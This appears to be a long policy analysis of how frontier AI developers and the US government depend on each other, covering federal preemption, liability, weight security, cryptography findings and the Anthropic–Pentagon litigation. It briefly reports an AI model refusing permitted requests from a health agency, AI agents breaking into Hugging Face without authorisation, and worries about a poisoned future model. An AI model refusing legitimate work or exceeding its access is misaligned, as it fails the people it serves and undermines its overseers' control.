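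The companies are giving credits and tools, not cash. The White House has not explained how it calculated their value or when the companies will deliver them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. The Straits Times' *Trump secures US$2.4 billion AI pledge as he honours tech executives* notes that it is also unclear how the companies will reserve capacity for scientists while paying customers compete for it.

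For Anthropic and OpenAI, the pledges equal about a day and a half of spending on computing at 2026 rates. The companies could easily withdraw this support, but the scientists would find it harder to replace. The programme also depends on companies in other ways. Large teams applying for a $293 million round of Genesis funding had to include a private partner, and companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories among the participants in the first 278 awards, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

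### One rulebook instead of fifty

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI safety. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress to turn the requirements these laws share into a federal law, add to it, and then override state laws that regulate the same risks. OpenAI would leave the states in charge of other matters, including electricity.

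Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

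Developers have had little success with this request so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a multi-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal those laws himself. His administration has also repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation in favour of what he calls "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

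If the three state laws are as similar as OpenAI says, complying with all of them should cost little more than complying with one. A federal override would be more useful to developers as protection against a much harsher state law in future. But if Congress later tightened the federal law, developers would have to follow the stricter rules nationwide.

### Protection from lawsuits

Courts have not yet settled how much a developer owes the victims when a customer uses its model for fraud or a cyberattack. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. A developer that chose to join one would have to show that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it in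 tort, the branch of law that lets victims claim compensation. Developers that did not join could still be sued.

Ball wants several certifiers to compete, so that nobody has to guess in advance which way of checking a developer works best. He prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers change their models almost weekly and thresholds soon become outdated. He also thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly.

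The obvious objection is that the deal removes a reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs $4 million and would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. Expected damage would fall by $5 million a year, so a developer that had to pay for the harm would have a financial reason to take the precaution. A certified developer would have such a reason only if the certifier required the precaution.

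So the public would depend on the certifiers, which would be tempted to be lenient because they compete for developers' business. Ball includes safeguards against this, but officials would have to judge whether each certifier's standards were good enough. That would take much of the speed and skill that Ball doubts a government regulator would have.

The best argument for Ball's trade is that lawsuits are poorly suited to preventing very large harms. A company can't pay out more than it has, so once damages exceed its assets, the threat of a lawsuit stops growing with the harm. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, while a certifier can require precautions beforehand. The case for giving up lawsuits is much weaker for ordinary fraud, where victims could collect. A cap on damages would leave developers some reason to take care and might still persuade them to join.

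The protection would also be limited to misuse by customers. In July 2026 many AI agents accessed Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without authorisation. If nobody had told such agents to break in, a court might find that no customer had misused them and that the protection did not apply.

OpenAI says the law should not give developers "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility. Federal policy is also moving away from Ball's idea for now. According to Baker Botts, a White House task force is considering how existing liability law could hold AI companies to account.

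### Antitrust, copyright and copied models

Ball also warns that companies that share safety research risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. OpenAI has asked for "legal certainty" so that developers can exchange threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

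On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour should be much easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product, since customers may see a joint delay as a cartel limiting supply. Some safety measures developers discuss would involve such delays, so they have reason to want the government to tell them first whether these would be legal.

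Eleven days after the lawsuit, the White House brought several large technology companies together to sign a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and hire outside auditors. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but his approval doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

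In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect its ability to train on copyrighted works. A president can support that position, but under existing law the courts decide whether such training is "fair use", a copyright exception that allows some unlicensed copying. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not. Other judges can disagree with that ruling. Anthropic agreed to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, more than seven times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

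Developers also want help against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing products, but Reuters reported in November 2026 that the practice is common and not itself illegal. An American company will also struggle to enforce its terms of service in China. Three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September. The accusation may embarrass those companies, but stopping them would take stronger measures, such as sanctions or tighter controls on access.

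### Who bears the financial risk?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. With a government guarantee, the state promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so lenders accept a lower interest rate and taxpayers bear the risk. After an outcry, Friar withdrew the suggestion, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded assurances from the White House that the government would not rescue OpenAI or its competitors, Quartz reports.

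Trump's July 2025 order, signed four months before the dispute, listed loans and loan guarantees among the kinds of support the government could offer large data centres. Officials had therefore ruled out rescuing a developer but could still guarantee a particular project. This distinction matters less if one developer rents most of the space in a project, because the project would fail if that developer did.

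Denials don't rule out a rescue either. If an intelligence agency thinks that losing a model would amount to unilateral disarmament, officials will be under pressure to rescue its maker, whatever they promised. Lenders may expect a rescue and charge less for the risk. Warren also worries about proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies, which would give it another reason to rescue them and to regulate them lightly.

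### Protection that officials can withdraw

Much of the help that developers get from Washington is forbearance, meaning that officials choose not to enforce a law as strictly as they could. That can change quickly. In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI companies. By mid-October it had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

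The FTC did not need a new law for any of this. Even Ball's proposal would not have helped the companies, because it leaves consumer protection law in force.

A consumer regulator had good reason to ask questions after a series of break-ins by AI agents. It has not established that either company broke the law, and its investigation doesn't prove that the government was punishing anyone. But the regulator's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned AI companies not to use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors, and he is a vice chair of the White House task force on liability. A developer that wants a favour from the administration may find it hard to tell an ordinary investigation from pressure, and might become more cautious about criticising the government even if nobody has threatened it.

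Companies on good terms with the president can lose favours too. On October 8, a few hours before Trump gave Microsoft's chief executive a medal, the vice president announced that the administration was suspending Microsoft and other companies from a visa programme.

### What could developers get elsewhere?

By Emerson's definition, how much a developer depends on Washington is determined partly by whether another government could supply the same thing. Other governments' ability to do so differs considerably between electricity and law.

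| What developers need | Could a US state supply it? | Could another country supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Yes, states and cities already decide much of this | Yes, for data centres on its soil |
| Grid connection | Partly, under federal rules for interstate lines | Yes, if the US lets the chips go there |
| Override of state AI laws | No, but states can copy each other's laws | No |
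| Protection from misuse lawsuits | Yes, for claims under its own law | Only for claims under its own law |
| Antitrust exemption | Not from federal law | Not from US law |
| Right to train on copyrighted works | No, copyright is federal law | Partly, for training done there |
| Action against distillation | Very little | Only with China's cooperation, for Chinese companies |
| Loans and guarantees | Yes, on a smaller scale | Yes |

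Developers have the most choice over electricity. Two North Carolina legislators, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, argued against local bans, saying that blocked data centres would go to Virginia or overseas. They were arguing for construction, but the threat is credible because Texas is already competing for these projects. Foreign governments can also provide funding. Japan is putting $33.3 billion into the gas plants for the Ohio data centre under a trade and investment agreement with the United States.

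A developer can choose among states mainly before construction starts. It can't move a half-finished campus, so the host state or city can ask for more, such as higher grid payments or cuts in power use during shortages. Economists call this hold-up. The developer can reduce the risk by spreading its computing across several states, though each new site may bring another long wait for a grid connection.

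Moving abroad does much less to solve a developer's legal problems than its electricity problems. A developer with American customers is still subject to American courts, and to the FTC if it misleads consumers. US export controls also limit where it can put its most advanced chips. The federal government therefore has more power over developers through law than through electricity, although a president usually needs Congress to grant them lasting legal protection. His officials can open an investigation without Congress.

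## How do developers and governments rely on each other for security?

Only the American government can investigate a foreign spy in San Francisco, whereas a developer that can't get electricity in one state can try another. Developers need the government's help because their most valuable asset, a model's weights, is a set of files. Someone who steals the weights gets many of the model's abilities without paying billions of dollars to train it, and can run it without the developer's safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains. The developer can't switch off the stolen copy or see what the thief does with it.

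Governments have their own reason to worry about the theft of model weights. A foreign agency that stole Mythos's weights could search American networks for weaknesses, as the NSA already searches foreign ones.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways to steal model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. In July 2026 Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda for the whole field, in which they estimated how long it would take to reach the top three levels.

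| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop | Estimated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | No estimate |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About 1 year |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 2–3 years |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least 5 years, with help from national-security agencies |

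These times are informed guesses. More than 20 experts helped choose the agenda's priorities, but individual authors wrote the analysis of each one. Several authors work for Irregular, a company that tests developers' security and could gain business from the recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or slightly below it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic had admitted in August that its defences could not stop the most sophisticated state hackers, and said no leading developer's could. If the agenda's estimate is right, developers cannot reach SL5 until at least mid-2031. They will train many generations of models before then, and a determined state could probably steal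 any of them.

Better security also slows a developer down, because it requires cutting systems off from outside networks and letting fewer employees see sensitive work. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. A delay that long lets a competitor that skips the same precautions gain ground. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

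### What only a state can supply

Gekker and colleagues give two main reasons why companies can't reach SL5 alone. The first is that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of society. That is a good argument for subsidies or regulation, but it doesn't show that a rich company couldn't pay for the work itself. The second, stronger reason is that some kinds of protection depend on powers that companies don't have.

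- **Intelligence on attackers.** Spy agencies can learn which foreign groups are targeting a developer and how they work. They can also test its defences with methods that private testers can't easily copy.
- **Vetting of staff.** Employers usually check criminal records and past jobs. A government security clearance also examines a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and may include a polygraph test.
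- **Counter-intelligence.** The state can track foreign spies and arrest people who work for them. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Officials have not said that a foreign state was involved.
- **Retaliation.** A government can answer a theft with sanctions or diplomatic penalties. The United States has not said what it would do if another state stole a model's weights, and Gekker and colleagues found no office in charge of deciding.

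The OpenAI case also points to a weakness that better protection of weights, such as keeping them in an isolated data centre, would not fix. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a spy can learn a valuable training method from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Developers therefore need to know whom they can trust.

Vetting would also give the government more influence inside a company than other kinds of help would. If researchers needed a clearance to work on the best models, officials could delay or refuse one, and the company would have few ways to object. Researchers with family abroad would probably have the most trouble getting cleared. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could slow research and make developers less attractive to the best people.

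### What governments learn from developers

Developers can find software flaws in numbers that governments would struggle to match. In the first month of restricted testing, Mythos found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws for about 50 partner organisations, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found.

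Government offices use many of the same browsers and operating systems as the public, so they benefit when a company fixes flaws in them. But somebody has to write each fix and get users to install it, and until then a list of flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

Developers can also notice attacks that an intelligence agency might miss, because they can see how customers use their cloud services. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code against technology firms and government agencies, with people doing as little as 10 to 20% of the work. The company did not reveal how it had detected the hackers or linked them to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), so outsiders could not check its conclusion. If the hackers had run stolen weights on their own computers, Anthropic would have had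 no customer activity to examine.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories, including Microsoft, sell security products and would profit from more spending on cyber defence. They also know more than most governments about what unreleased models can do.

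The US government has sought direct knowledge of frontier models since 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute test new models before and after release (SC Magazine, *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*). Testing can't certify a general-purpose model as safe in every use. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that testing is valuable mainly because it gives the government a head start in defending its own networks and attacking other networks.

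### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the second half of 2026, developers told the government that models were getting better at solving the mathematical problems that cryptography relies on. This was more alarming than software flaws because cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets, and those problems should be too hard for an eavesdropper to solve.

Some of this work was public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

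The unpublished work worried officials much more. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a federal AI testing centre that they were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the research. It also wanted any further work confined to small teams that coordinated closely with the NSA, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

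On December 2 the NSA warned the public that AI companies' discoveries posed a "significant threat" to some encryption, though not an immediate one. It urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid. American and British authorities had set a goal of finishing the move by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

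Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also brought forward their deadline for moving their own systems to the new standards by several years, to mid-2027.

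The companies did not mention a request to pause. They wrote that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) described this as apparently confirming that they were continuing their tests.

The companies' own experience supports their argument. If two competitors found weaknesses separately within months, a Chinese laboratory might find them too. But doing the research also creates the risk of theft. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the security ratings make that fear reasonable.

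The time a pause could gain depends on how far behind the other side is. If China's best open-weight models trail in mathematics by the same six to seven months as on cyber tasks, a pause would delay a Chinese discovery by about that long at most. That might be enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to upgrade their own systems, but not for organisations working towards 2031. A pause also wouldn't protect encrypted messages that foreign agencies have already copied and hope to read later. Limiting the work to small, well-protected teams looks more useful than stopping it, because defenders could keep learning which systems to replace and fewer people would have secrets to leak.

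### Why each side has reason to keep secrets

A developer that wants government help must reveal its weaknesses and what its models can do, and officials can use that information against it. After the companies reported their progress in cryptography, the government asked them to stop. The Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and the FTC has sought documents on safety incidents. A developer that expects to lose a product after reporting a problem has a reason to delay the report or avoid looking for the problem.

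The NSA poses a particular difficulty because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. If a developer tells it about a flaw, the agency could warn everyone or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

The US National Security Agency has damaged trust in its security work before. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that it had pushed a flawed random number generator into a government encryption standard, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026). Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, thinks AI will inevitably discover more back doors like this one, and says officials and AI executives want to keep this kind of knowledge from the public.

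The NSA's conduct in December is evidence against the broadest version of that suspicion. It warned the public sooner than the companies had expected and told people to adopt encryption that the new findings don't affect. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to stay quiet. The NSA could still use them against older systems in the meantime.

Governments take a risk too when they share secrets. A warning that a particular group is planning an attack may reveal how a spy agency found out. Officials who test a developer's defences may have to expose some of their hacking methods, and a company with SL3 security may not be able to protect what it learns. Developers could also use official warnings about China when they lobby for favourable rules.

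Gekker and colleagues suggest a dedicated organisation for sharing information, like those that banks and energy companies already have. Developers could report incidents without revealing who was affected, and rules would allow others to use the reports only to reduce risk. The law could also protect those who reported in good faith.

This would ease developers' worries about lawsuits and about competitors seeing their reports. It would do less to reassure a developer that feared export controls, unless the law also limited how officials could use its reports. The organisation's files would also be a tempting target, because they would describe weaknesses across the industry.

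### Safety measures that the public can't see

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 5, 2026 that the White House and the developers were working on secret safety measures to address some of these problems. Lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

The measure with the most leaked details is a framework for testing frontier models' cyber capabilities before release. According to Axios reporting relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), companies place a new model in a secure environment where officials can examine it, and their own employees have only limited use of it for 30 days. Participation is officially voluntary, and open-source models are exempt. The administration classified both the framework and the test.

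By mid-October the administration still had not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it was unclear who could see it, which models it covered, and whether developers could still share their models with foreign governments. Britain depends on such sharing for its access to Mythos. If Washington told developers to stop sharing new models abroad, British officials could lose early warning of the next discovery.

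Officials have a good reason to hide the test, because developers could train a model to pass a published one and foreign agencies could learn which abilities worry the United States most. But the White House could keep the test questions secret and still say who makes the decisions, how long they may take and how a company can challenge one.

The lawmakers' complaint is strongest on these procedural points. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that its reasons for keeping this scrutiny quiet are unclear. Without published rules, a developer can't easily tell whether officials treated its competitor more leniently, and legislators can't judge whether a delay protected the public or punished a company that had fallen out of favour.

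## What can a government do when a developer refuses its terms?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a developer refusing a government's terms. In early 2026 the company declined to let the military use Claude for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from all federal agencies and military contractors. Two courts have since ruled on that response, with opposite results. The court files include emails and memos that would normally have stayed private.

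### From a contract to a ban

The two sides agree on most of what happened, which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her August ruling. When Anthropic won its $200 million agreement in July 2025, its usage policy for defence customers was already looser than its commercial one. Officials could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a person deciding. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top secret work with those limits in place.

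In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Starting December 4, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft clauses for three months. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

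That month US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. Michael later said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as Maduro's capture. Lin could not tell from the evidence whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

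On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

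In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic, and that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked Claude that same day, including the one that manages the federal workforce.

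Michael finished a four-page risk memo afterwards, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with other suppliers.

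### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case starts with accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". If every supplier added its own limits, a commander would have to check each one's policies as well as the law.

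Even a reasonable limit can be hard to apply quickly. Suppose a missile-defence crew has seconds to respond and lets software choose which incoming missiles to hit first. People could argue for a long time about whether that counts as fully autonomous. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 4 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but Michael took the offer as a demand for a role in the chain of command, as a military officer understandably would.

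Planners should worry more about limits trained into a model than about limits in a contract, because a contract dispute can wait until after a battle, but a model that refuses a request during the battle fails when it is needed. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with its partners to fix the problem. A health agency can usually wait for such a fix, but a military unit in combat may not be able to.

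Anthropic bases its case against autonomous weapons on what it knows about its own product. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that the proposed limits came from studying how the company's models fail. Reporting a product's technical limits is not the same as making military policy. But Anthropic would have less reason to refuse as its models improve.

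The company's objection to mass surveillance would apply even if Claude did the work perfectly. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to deal with. An official might lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read those of millions of people and build a file on each. Limiting a model to "all lawful uses" gives no protection against that if the law itself needs changing. But deciding how to change the law is a job for legislators, so the Pentagon's argument about accountability is strongest here.

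One seller's refusal doesn't settle policy for the country, though, because the Pentagon could still buy from another. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Anthropic also proposed a clause to answer the complaint about a veto. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* quotes sworn testimony by the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, that under the clause the licence would give Anthropic no "right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

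The parties agreed on more than Hegseth's and Trump's posts suggest. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" when he met its leaders. They disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do more than switch to another supplier.

They still disagree about what Anthropic forbids. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, lists weapons development among the uses the company allowed. Michael may have meant the stricter commercial terms, which some defence contractors might be using.

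### Two statutes with similar wording

Hegseth signed two designation letters on the same day, each under a different law, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, protects the Pentagon's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security that applies to federal agencies generally. Anthropic had to challenge the letters in separate courts, and the Pentagon needed to win only one case to keep Claude out of its systems.

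Both laws define "supply chain risk" as the risk that someone will do something to a product. Their definitions differ in a few words:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do it | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
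| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Warning to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, but an agency can delay it in an emergency |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

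Under either law, the official in charge must also find in writing that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin decided the § 3252 case on August 27. She concluded that Congress meant the statute to address covert attacks on government systems, such as a foreign agency hiding malicious code in a component. She held that a company that argues openly over contract terms, however stubbornly, is not an adversary in that sense.

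By then the government had given up much of its factual case. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government offered no evidence that the company could do this. Its lawyers then argued that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only their claim that they could no longer trust the company.

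Lin also found that officials had skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would be enough, but he did not discuss any.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael, in his memo, gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted.

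The judge struck down the designation and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which the government's own lawyers admitted had no basis in law. Anthropic lost only its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### The Washington ruling

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that Anthropic deliberately shapes how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that this is enough to "manipulate" the product.

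Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". But he held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to an Associated Press report carried by myMotherLode. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

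The majority relied on past refusals and on the dispute over the overseas operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic had since resolved the problems behind those refusals. According to the National Law Review, the majority also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" without reviewing Claude system by system.

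At the hearing in May, Katsas said that the AI the military would need in three months would be totally different from today's, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a harder problem for Anthropic, because tests of the current Claude can't settle whether the next one is safe to use.

Lin answered a similar argument by saying that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. This answer holds if the tests would catch a hidden fault, which nobody can guarantee. But the Pentagon faces the same risk with OpenAI, Google and every other developer, so the risk is a better argument for stricter testing than for excluding one company.

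### Can both courts be right?

They can, based on the wording of the statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, because "adversary" suggests hostility and "any person" doesn't.

The findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism led to the punishment, while the D.C. majority saw no causal link and blamed the failed negotiation. The majority's view is supported by the fact that Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the threat to the contract term. But the threat came after weeks of press coverage, and Michael's memo complained about the publicity.

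The rulings may differ partly because Lin was ruling on broader measures than the D.C. Circuit was. The Pentagon can plausibly say that it removed Claude from military systems because it couldn't get the contract it wanted. It can much less easily explain why a company that sells boots to the military should stop using Claude in its accounts department, and the measures before Lin went that far.

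Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for unrelated business. In practice the ban may spread further. The National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether the contract clause covers uses that only indirectly support military work, such as personnel software that runs on Claude. Some contractors may find it simpler to drop Anthropic altogether.

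### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the D.C. panel, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. Her dissent relied on the common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. For example, a courthouse sign banning "knives, guns and other items" would not cover sandwiches. By the same logic, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

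The majority's reading also makes the word "maliciously" nearly redundant. If changing how a product works counts as manipulation whatever the reason, then adding an unwanted function counts even without malice. In the majority's favour, the same list includes "extract data" without requiring any motive.

A broader objection is that almost any supplier would fit the majority's definition. The National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills could "deny" the government access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raises the case of a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. Henderson wrote that a contractor in a dispute would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

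Officials would still need to find that no milder measure was available. That requirement won't stop many designations if judges accept the wish to end all dealings with the developer as reason enough for that finding.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words show which threats it was worried about (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

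Seventeen former national security officials backed the request. According to MeriTalk, they argued that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, and that "conclusion first and justification later" is a sign of pretext. The administration replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Law360 (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to accept because the ruling could apply to any company that sells software to the government.

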